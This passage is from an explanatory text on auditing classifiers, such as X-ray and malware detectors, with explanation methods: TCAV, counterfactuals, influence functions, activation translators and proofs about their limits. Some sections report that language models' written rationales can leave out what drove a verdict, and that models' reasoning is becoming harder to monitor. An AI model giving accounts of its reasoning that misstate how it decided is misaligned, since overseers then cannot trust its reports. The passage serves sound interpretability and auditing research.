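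A concept activation vector comes from the same kind of fit. It is the list of fitted weights, scaled to length 1, and it gives the direction in which the activations move when a tag appears. Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, measure what a small step in that direction does to the score. Let h(x) be the layer's activations for film x, g the rest of the network, which turns them into the final sum z, and v the concept activation vector. The sensitivity is

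S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇g lists how fast z rises with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If S is positive, a little more "tag" in this layer would raise z. The full procedure, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), computes the share of a class's cases for which S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for tags means that S is positive on 90% of the diseased films, however small the effect on each. Kim and colleagues also repeat the calculation with random sets of pictures and discard concepts whose scores do not differ from those of the random sets.

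A network can represent a concept without using it. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that responds to metal edges and one that responds to soft shadows, and the rest of the network computes z = 3 × shadow. A probe can recover the tag perfectly from the first activation, although the tag has no effect on any verdict. If tags and shadows occur independently in the auditor's films, v is (1, 0) and the sensitivity score is correctly zero, since S = 0 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 0.

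But if every tagged film in the auditor's collection also has a shadow and no untagged film does, the fit cannot separate the two properties, and v becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71). S rises to 2.1 on every film and the TCAV score is 1, so the auditor concludes that tags drive the verdict, even though the network has not changed. Comparing with random pictures would not expose the mistake, because the direction does affect the score.

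Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trace many misleading results to testing one concept at a time. They found that both probes and concept activation vectors flagged an artefact that was absent from a skin-cancer network's training data. They add that separate scores cannot show whether the list of concepts is complete. A brain-disease network may score highly for sex, age and income and still rely on a genuine sign of disease that nobody put on the list. Probes and concept activation vectors remain popular because they work on any trained model without retraining it or needing its training data. However, they need cases labelled for each concept, and medical researchers often have only a few hundred.

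As of 2026, a high concept score is a reason to investigate a suspected shortcut, and it counts for more if the auditor's collection of examples separates the shortcut from everything that usually accompanies it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise using TCAV only for a visible shortcut that the auditor already has in mind, and testing that shortcut against the class it accompanies.

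Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tried to find concepts without a list drawn up in advance. Their program divides a sound clip into segments a tenth of a second long, masks some of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important segments, roughly a tenth of the clip, and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. Another language model looks for recurring concepts in the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and a concept is kept only if descriptions from at least three of the six models support it.

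They tested this on five classifiers whose training clips paired one sound with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the classifiers had learned the accompanying sound as a shortcut, since they did significantly worse on clips without it. The procedure identified three of these four shortcuts. It listed laughter for one classifier, male speech for another, and "speaking" for a classifier of liquid sounds trained on clips with women talking. For the fourth shortcut, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening. The fifth classifier had not learned its accompanying sound, a clock, as a shortcut, and the procedure did not list a clock for it. Some descriptions were wrong, such as an explosion for applause and a sneeze for a small dog's yelp. The test covered only five pairs of sounds, but the result is encouraging for outside auditors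 because the procedure doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

### Altered cases

A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the case that differs as little as possible from the original and gets the opposite verdict. If the detector f flags films that score at least t, the search for a flagged film x is for the copy x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t

where d measures how different the two are. Someone has to choose d. It may count the features that change, or add up the changes in every pixel.

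In the two-input detector, which computes z = 4 × tag + 0.2 × shadow, a film with both features scores 0.985. If the threshold is 0.6, removing the shadow leaves the film flagged at 0.982, while removing the tag lowers the score to 0.55 and clears the film. Removing the tag is therefore the smallest change that reverses the verdict. At a threshold of 0.52, only removing both features would reverse it. The explanation depends on the threshold as well as the network, which suits an audit because people acted on the verdict, not the raw score.

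Altered cases also show combinations that single scores do not, such as whether a phishing detector raises an alarm only when an email contains both links and images or whether one of them is enough. If both are required, deleting either the links or the images would clear the email. These two explanations are equally short, and a report that gives only one of them is incomplete.

With real images, a plain search for the smallest pixel change that reverses a network's verdict usually fails to give a useful explanation. The change it finds is often a speckle too faint to see. The speckle does reverse the verdict, but a radiologist learns nothing from it about lungs or tags. Researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic pictures by using an image generator, a second network that has learned to produce chest films from a short list of numbers. A program finds the list that reproduces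 the disputed film, then adjusts the numbers step by step until the detector's score crosses the threshold, and the generator draws the film at each step. Experts then compare the first and last pictures for many patients and describe what changed.

If a metal tag consistently disappears from the pictures, the experts can name the shortcut without having suspected it beforehand. They could also identify a shortcut based on overall contrast, which a heat map cannot show. The weak point is the generator, which may have been trained on too few tags to draw one, and then the tag would never appear in the results. It may also change two things together, such as the tag and the patient's posture, because they occurred together in its training data. The experts would then report a change in posture that had no effect on the score.

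An auditor should therefore give more weight to rerunning the detector on a real film with only the tag edited out than to the generated pictures, provided the edit left no marks of its own. Researchers trust such edits enough to judge other methods by them. Adebayo and colleagues add a tag to images that a network had not put in the tag's class and count how many move into it. They classify the network as reliant on the tag if the share that moves is above 85%, and as normal if it stays below 10% for every class and every shortcut they planted.

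### Training examples

A network learns a shortcut from its training data, so an auditor may want to know which cases it came from. The auditor can measure one film's contribution directly by deleting the film, training the network again and comparing the scores. Doing this for each of 1,000 films means training 1,000 networks. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the results from the finished model, without retraining.

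Let L(z) be the loss for training film z, a number that measures how far the network's score is from the label, and let n be the number of training films. Deleting z changes the score of a disputed film x by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients here are with respect to the weights, not the pixels. ∇L(z) measures how the loss on training film z changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. Its inverse converts ∇L(z) into a change in the weights, and multiplying by ∇f(x) converts that into a change in the score. The method ranks the training films by this last change. A common variant uses the loss on the disputed film instead of its score.

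A detector with a single weight, θ, makes the formula easy to check. It gives every film the score θ, and its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a diseased film and 0 for a healthy one. Trained on the 1,000 films of the tag example, it settles at θ = 0.1, the share of diseased films. Here ∇f(x) and H are both 1, and for a diseased film ∇L is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The formula predicts that deleting one diseased film lowers the score by 0.0009, and retraining on the other 999 films lowers it by 0.000901.

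The estimate is worse for groups. Adding up the predictions for all 90 tagged films with disease gives a drop of 0.081, whereas retraining without them gives 0.089. A shortcut usually comes from a group of cases, so this error matters more to an auditor than the tiny error for a single film.

For a real network, H is far too large to write down. With ten million weights it would have 100 trillion entries. Programs therefore approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient through many small steps, or treat the layers as if they did not affect one another, which splits H into manageable blocks. A later method, TracIn, drops H altogether. It uses copies of the network saved during training and adds up, over those copies,

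η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

where η is the size of the training step at that point. A training film scores highly if learning from it pushed the weights in a direction that also reduced the loss on the disputed film. TRAK, another later method, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list with random projections, treats the network as a weighted sum near its final weights, and averages the results over several trained copies. Datamodels do what LIME does, with training cases in place of image patches: researchers train many copies of the network on random subsets of the data and fit a weighted sum that predicts the verdict from the cases included.

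The rankings these methods produce are harder to verify than to generate. The influence formula assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss, but developers of deep networks usually stop earlier. Retraining a network on the same data from another random start may also change the disputed film's score noticeably, and this change can be larger than the effect of any one training film.

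A ranking also doesn't identify what the top cases have in common with the disputed one. If a malware detector clears a malicious installer and the top 40 training files are installers wrongly labelled clean, the list almost explains the error and shows which labels to correct. But if the top 40 cases behind an X-ray verdict are all films from one hospital, the link could be the tag, the machine's contrast or the sickness of the patients. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the ranking for an input that contains the suspected shortcut, so here too the auditor must already have a shortcut in mind. The ranking then provides a shortlist of training cases that may have influenced the verdict. To show that those films caused it, someone would have to train the network several times with and without them, and only the developer is likely to have the data and computers for that.

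### Written reasons

Some triage systems now use a language model, which can simply write down a reason with its verdict. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, gave six language models the same extracted evidence about 1,195 Windows and Linux programs: the files' structure, the outside functions they call, web addresses and other text found inside them. In the direct arrangement, the model returns a label, a confidence and a short justification. The instructions warn it against treating a single function or piece of text as proof of malicious behaviour. (In another arrangement, fixed rules compute the verdict from the model's written claims.)

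An analyst can read such a justification in seconds and check its facts against the file. A justification that mentions a web address missing from the file is wrong, but finding the address there doesn't show whether it influenced the label. Choi makes this point about rationales in general and cites earlier experiments in which explanations left out factors that had influenced the answer. In other experiments, researchers changed the models' written reasoning and found that the effect on the final answer varied by task and model.

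*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether language models' explanations of themselves are faithful, partly because a faithful account would require separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. The explanations are also difficult to test, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If an auditor deletes a suspicious address cited in an explanation and the label changes after a single run, that proves little. The auditor would have to compare many runs with the address to many without it. *From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that asking for an explanation can make the model's predictions worse, so an auditor who adds that request afterwards is examining a slightly different system from the one that made the decision.

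A related problem arises when a model's reasons are not saved with its verdict. Choi kept only the label and the confidence from the main runs. To study the justifications, Choi later submitted the same evidence to three of the models again, and describes the new texts as separate responses, not as the reasons given with the recorded verdicts. A security company that keeps only the verdict and asks for the reason a month later would also get a separate response, which an investigator could easily mistake for the original reason.

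Written rationales are useful in 2026 as summaries of the evidence. In Choi's tests, the justifications helped to identify the malware's family almost as well as the itemised claims did. This result concerns the content of the text, and no one has shown that rationales reliably record how a model reached its verdict. Models' reasoning is also becoming less visible in what they write, as the UK AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

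### Internal activity turned into text

Researchers who do not want to depend on what a model writes about itself can try to translate its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the translator from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser V, receives one layer's activations h at one point in a text and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

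‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the recovered ones. The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in h if R can recover h from it. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the finished translators reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable, so in principle the two copies could end up using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this by starting both copies on ordinary summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far. The resulting descriptions read naturally but contain false details. For example, if a passage refers to a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the passage does not mention. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring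 points in the text is more likely to be true, so the researchers look for themes and repetitions.

The researchers had some success with this when an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, so the researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English next to answers still in the original language.

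Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested translators on audit-like tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B. One task was to find information present in the model's activations but poorly reflected in its answers, such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the translated activations than from the original text.

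Another task resembles the hospital tag problem. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a small black square beside each correct option, followed by a question with the square beside a wrong one. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, Bazzani and Mossing ran it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the error. A second language model then had to determine this from the translated activations. Its success did not improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, nor when the translator received activations from more layers and earlier positions, although most other results did improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done in a different case. If they are right, an auditor will still have to run the altered case to find out whether a shortcut decided the verdict, even with a better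 translator.

More training can also make the descriptions less reliable in their details. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training signal that slows this increase. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy during a short final phase of training. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

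The translator starts from copies of the model it examines, so it suits a language model that sorts malware, but a chest X-ray network would need a different method. Anthropic used such translators when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and its researchers corroborated the findings with independent methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems as models grow more capable.

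## What can be proved about the limits of explanations

Researchers have proved several limits of explanations that would remain even if every program ran perfectly and every sample were large enough. Each proof holds only under its assumptions, and some concern guarantees that cover every possible network or explanations that leave nothing out. An audit can often rely on weaker guarantees or less complete explanations.

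### An audit question as a statistical test

An auditor who reads a heat map usually wants to know how the detector behaves, for example whether its score would change if the tag on this film were slightly dimmer. Bilodeau and colleagues treat that question as a hypothesis test. The auditor must decide, from the attribution scores alone, whether the output stays the same when a given feature moves by up to δ from its actual value or changes by at least ε.

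The auditor's test has a sensitivity and a specificity of its own, just as a detector does. Here, sensitivity is the chance of reporting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of reporting none when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case over all networks that fit each hypothesis. An auditor who tosses a coin gets 50% for both, and one who always reports a response gets 100% and 0%. With any kind of guessing the two add up to 1. For every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

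sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Four invented detectors show why. Each has a single input, the brightness of the corner with the tag, which is 0.6 for the film and 0 for the baseline. The output changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Detector | Output at 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.7 | Attribution | Responds near 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.5 | No |
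| B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| D | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | Yes |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0.6 minus the output at 0. A and B therefore get the same attribution, although only B responds to small changes. D gets zero, although it responds exactly as B does. If an auditor who sees an attribution of 0.5 reports a response with probability p, the auditor is right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p, so the worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. The full proof constructs such pairs for networks with many inputs, using linearity to isolate the score of one feature.

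The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline reaches outside the range the auditor is asking about, and that the family of possible networks includes functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table. Ordinary networks whose units turn negative values into zero can compute any such function. The theorem does not apply if the auditor knows that the detector is a plain weighted sum, and in that case the auditor can tell from the attributions how the detector behaves. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. For small enough changes, the auditor can use the gradient to answer the question without error.

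A worst-case result does not show that SHAP is misleading about the networks that training produces, since training might never produce anything like detector D. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with random coefficients and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets.

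The image experiments tested single pixels, but a radiologist looks at a bright region of a heat map, so the experiments don't show how well a map can locate something as large as a tag. They are evidence against the common habit of taking a positive score to mean that more of a feature would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the network ignores it.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing the question precisely and then running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. The network then cannot confine a response of size ε to an extremely narrow range of feature values, where random trials would miss it. The auditor tries n random values within the distance δ and reports a response if any of them changes the output. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

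1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1 and an auditor looks for a 1% change in the output when the feature changes by up to 5%, the term in brackets is 0.6, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number also depends on L, which auditors seldom know for a deep network. If L were 100, a single feature would need 575 runs instead of five to reach a sensitivity of 90%.

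Testing the effect of painting over the tag takes only one extra run because it is one particular change. Testing whether *any* change within a range would matter takes far more computing. An auditor can therefore save a great deal of computing by deciding beforehand which change the dispute is about.

### How simple a network has to be

The contrast between weighted sums and rich networks suggests that explanations are more useful when the auditor already knows the model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this idea into theorems. They start with all the models the auditor considers possible. The verdict on a case rules out every model that would have given a different output, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the remaining models can label a random sample of other cases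 in fewer ways than before.

By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. Anchors and SHAP with the interventional rule are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. An anchor is a rule, such as "more than three links and at least one image", for which nearly all cases that satisfy it get the same verdict. These methods become informative if the auditor knows that the tree is shallow or that the function changes slowly and smoothly.

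A small calculation shows how such knowledge helps. Suppose a film scores 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, and the gradient for the tag's brightness is 1. If the auditor knows that this slope cannot change by more than 2 per unit of brightness, then dimming the tag by 0.2 must bring the score down to at most

0.6 − 1 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.44

and the film would not be flagged. Without a limit on how fast the slope can change, the score could turn upwards again right next to the film, and the gradient would prove nothing about a tag that is 0.2 dimmer.

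Günther and colleagues prove their results for data in tables and leave images to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging or exploration, where people then test what the explanation suggests. They are concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where someone relies on the explanation itself. They suggest supplying the explanation with information about how stable the model is. A hospital could reasonably ask a vendor for that information, but the developer of a deep network may not have a useful limit to give.

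### Malware features that repeat each other

The theorems so far allow for networks that training may never produce. Mohseni and colleagues prove results about SHAP that depend on features carrying the same information, which are common in malware detection. Their results apply to the two-feature detector described earlier, which outputs B (high entropy) and ignores its duplicate, R. For the file with B = R = 1, the interventional rule scored B at 0.5 and R at 0.

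The conditional rule instead gives 0.25 each to B and R. Half of all files have high entropy, so the expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known. It rises to 1 once either is known, because each reveals the other. The feature added first therefore gets the whole 0.5, and the rule averages over the two orders. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if m features all reveal the same underlying fact, each gets 1/m of the credit, however many of them the detector reads. Adding three more copies of B to the table would therefore reduce B's own score to 0.1, even though the detector would be the same.

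R does not have to match B exactly. For a detector that reads only B, the score of R is

φ_R = ½ × (E[output | R = 1] − E[output])

Suppose the analyst takes the averages from another dataset, where half of the files still have B = 1 but only 20% of those with R = 1 do. R's score is now ½ × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15, and B's is 0.65. The scores still add up to 0.5, so they pass a check of completeness. An analyst would conclude that R counted against calling this file malware, even though the detector does not use R.

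These results concern the conditional rule. An analyst who wants to know which features the detector reads can avoid them by using the interventional rule. Mohseni and colleagues object that this rule creates unreal files. They prove that such files arise whenever groups of features depend on each other, and they found such dependence in three public malware datasets. In two of them, the byte counts, text strings and entropy measures were strongly correlated. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the scores are wrong about the detector. In the example, the analyst learns that the detector reads B from the impossible file with R = 1 and B = 0.

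Mohseni and colleagues also tested the prediction about shared credit by adding exact copies of 20 features to a malware dataset. One copy of each feature should halve the credit of the original. For a detector built with LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, the credit fell by 49.5% and the accuracy did not change. The results were erratic with XGBoost, another program of this kind, where some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit and others gained.

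The match between 0.495 and 0.50 is weaker evidence than it looks. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, yet attribute the results to how the trees split on the copies. If the trees did use the copies, SHAP correctly credited them. Adding many more copies also left LightGBM's loss at 40% to 50%, when under the formula it should approach 100%. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that this is because the trees did not use most of the extra copies. Both detectors were tree models, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about neural networks, although the proofs apply to any model.

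Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, require that repeated information not disturb an explanation. For instance, listing a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important. One way to meet this requirement is to treat B and R as a single feature, which then gets 0.5 under either rule and in both datasets. But the explanation then no longer distinguishes B from R, which matters if one is a real sign of malware and the other is a shortcut.

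If B and R are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a detector that relies mostly on B, and retraining from a different random start may produce one that relies mostly on R. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each detector, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair. A faithful ranking has to put B first for one detector and R first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. They checked the proof with the proof-checking program Lean, and they recommend averaging scores across 25 or more separately trained models, which gives stable rankings with ties.

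The average describes what training tends to produce rather than the detector that cleared this particular file, so it is the wrong thing to examine when investigating a disputed verdict. An explanation can change when the detector does without being faulty. But the theorem does mean that an audit of one version may not apply to the next, even if the two are equally accurate and were trained on the same data.

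### A complete explanation that people can read

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies to explanations of every form, from one number per feature to a fuller account in words. They show that four things cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, people can read the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could calculate the model's output probabilities from the explanation alone, to any precision.

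People's understanding is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use length in its place. A readable explanation must at least be short. They measure the complexity of a task by C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y from the input x. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output, the main inequality is roughly

−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y | x)

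with lengths in bits, and leaving out a constant and a smaller logarithmic term. The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every possible output. A short code can then pick out the correct one, and the code needs only about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits, which is few if the model thinks the correct output likely. The explanation and the code together therefore produce y from x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

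Suppose a language model writes radiology reports, and one correct report takes at least 10,000 bits to specify, even for someone who has the film. If the model gives that report a probability of 2^−2,000, a completely faithful explanation of its output for this film needs about 8,000 bits. The explanation could be shorter if the model were worse or the task were easier.

The inequality barely constrains explanations of a detector that outputs only "flag" or "clear". A program can always specify an output by printing it, so C(y | x) cannot be much larger than the output itself, which here is a single bit. The theorem therefore does not rule out a short, completely faithful explanation of the detector's label, but it does not show that one exists. The constraint is stronger for systems that write long reports. Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also covers a network's internal values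 if one counts them as part of the output.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts that matter for the application. An incomplete explanation can still be enough for an audit. The question of whether the tag changed the verdict on one film has a short, exact answer, even if a full description of the network would be extremely long.

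### What outputs alone cannot settle

A regulator may want to know whether a system judges all patients by the same criteria, not only whether a particular change affects a particular verdict. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no explanation method that sees only inputs and outputs can certify this. They maintain that any such method gives the same explanations for some pair of models, one of which treats groups alike while the other does not.

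The proof, offered as a sketch, relies on a model that behaves differently on the auditor's cases and on the cases it handles in use, so the result is strongest when a developer can tell the two apart. If an auditor draws test cases at random from the live stream and the system cannot recognise them, the auditor would probably notice any difference that affects many cases, but could still miss a rare one.

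Another limit would remain even with unlimited queries, because two networks can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a property testable if any two models that give the same output on every input must either both have the property or both lack it. By this definition, outputs alone can show whether changing a feature can change the verdict, but not whether a network represents the tag somewhere in its middle layers.

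The malware example shows why "every input" matters. A detector that reads B and one that reads R give the same verdict on every file in which B and R are equal, so an auditor who submits only such files cannot tell the detectors apart. Telling them apart takes a file with R = 1 and B = 0, and if B and R are both calculated from the same bytes, there may be no such file. The detectors would then follow different procedures but give the same verdict on every real file. A security company could accept that, but someone who wanted to certify the procedure itself would need access to the detector's code or weights.

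### When explanations shorten an audit

In the same framework, explanations can help an auditor. A developer keeps a model hidden, and the auditor submits cases and receives a label and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether a certain feature can change the verdict, meaning whether any two cases that differ only in that feature get different labels. Yadav and colleagues ask how many queries the auditor needs to find out.

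Random testing works for any model, including a neural network, and doesn't require an explanation of the model's verdicts. If at least 1% of all pairs of inputs get different labels, testing 299 random pairs gives at least a 95% chance of finding one that does. For the hospital tag, each pair is the same film with and without the tag. If no pair differs, the auditor cannot rule out that the tag changes the label on fewer than 1% of films.

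A single query with a counterfactual explanation is enough to determine how strongly a linear classifier relies on each feature. The shortest way to change such a classifier's label is to move every feature in proportion to its weight, so any feature that the explanation leaves unchanged has a weight of zero. In the two-input detector, z = 4 × tag + 0.2 × shadow, suppose that both inputs can take any value. For the film with both features and a threshold of 0.6, the nearest film with the opposite verdict has 0.946 less tag and 0.047 less shadow. These changes are in the ratio 20 to 1, as are the weights.

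Anchors can be much less helpful. In the worst case, an honest anchor gives the auditor no information beyond the label. In an experiment on census data, however, typical anchors reduced the number of queries by more than half.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path that a case takes through the tree as the explanation. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of branching points and endpoints, which they call nodes. On average it was far smaller. These are their results for trees up to 15 levels deep:

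| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The savings come from favourable conditions, in which the auditor knows which family the model belongs to, the families are simple, and the developer answers truthfully. A path through a tree is also the computation itself, so it is certainly faithful. Yadav and colleagues do not extend the savings to neural networks. Their results are consistent with those of Günther and colleagues, in which explanations help most when the model is already known to be simple.

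### Explanations from an interested party

In a dispute, the hardest assumption to accept is that the answers are truthful. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When developers debug a model or build a diagnostic tool with doctors, everyone involved wants the most useful explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation the customer cannot contest.

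Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the explanation supplied can't be checked against a correct one. Several explanation methods are defensible, and each requires someone to choose settings and often a set of reference cases. On one dataset of credit applicants, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank that makes these choices itself can pick the most convenient explanation and still describe its procedure accurately.

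This argument is supported by examples but not proved, and it covers explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data. It also applies to hospitals and security companies, because the same relationship can change over time. A vendor and a clinic cooperate while they are choosing a threshold. After a missed tumour and a complaint, the vendor has an interest in showing that its network used the lung area of the image. Fixing the explanation method and its settings in the purchase contract would limit the vendor's freedom, but the vendor would still control the choices built into the network.

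Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the supplied explanations and test the decisions directly. Yadav and colleagues reach the same conclusion for anchors by counting queries. If the developer gives correct labels but may give false anchors, an auditor needs about 18,400 samples, by their formula, to check an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Random testing without explanations would answer the auditor's original question at the 1% level with 299 pairs.

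## Tests of explanations where the right answer is known

Proofs can establish what explanations cannot guarantee, but not how well the methods work on the networks that developers train. This is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary network relies on, so there is no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by pasting a tag onto the training films of one class. They train a network on the films, check by experiment that it relies on the tag, and then test whether the explanation method points to the tag. They also run the method on a network trained without the shortcut, because a method that points to the tag in both cases can't help an auditor tell which network relies on it.

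### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The hand networks, trained on 12,282 X-rays, sorted children's hands into five stages of bone development, from infancy to after puberty. The planted shortcut was a small text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, it always appeared with the pre-puberty class.

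The researchers used the test described earlier to confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, with thresholds of 85% for "relies" and 10% for "normal". If a network puts 160 of the 200 test films in classes other than pre-puberty, adding the shortcut must switch more than 136 of them for the network to count as relying on it. A network that switches on 40% of films belongs to neither group. The results therefore describe only networks that depend on a shortcut heavily or hardly at all, and many real detectors may fall in between.

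The researchers made the heat maps with four methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image, 50 in this case. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer as it moves backward through the network. Since the researchers knew where the tag was, they could draw the ideal map for a network that relies on it, with the tag marked and everything else blank. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. They treated values above 0.75 as high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak.

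| Question | Map under test | Compared with | Desirable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map reveal a known shortcut? | Relying network, tagged film | The ideal map | High |
| Does the map look unusual if the auditor has no tagged film? | Relying network, untagged film | A normal network's map of that film | Low |
| Does the map raise a false alarm? | Normal network, tagged film | The ideal map, or the relying network's map | Low |

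For a known tag the maps did fairly well, with similarities to the ideal map of 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand films. But they also marked the tag when the network did not rely on it. These are the average similarities to the ideal map for both kinds of network:

| Method | Hands: relies | Hands: normal | Knees: relies | Knees: normal | Dogs: relies | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
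| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An auditor needs a large gap between the two columns for each task. The largest gap is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on the hand films. For the dog photographs the gaps are small, and the plain gradient's map is slightly closer to the ideal map when the network ignores the tag. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag, and the auditor should still paint over the tag and compare the scores.

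Guided backpropagation produced the maps closest to the ideal, but it also raised the most false alarms. An older, simpler test, published by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, suggests why. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues cite research finding that methods that alter the backward pass, as guided backpropagation does, are largely insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers. Such a map may mostly trace sharp edges in the picture, including those of a tag. Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

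### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

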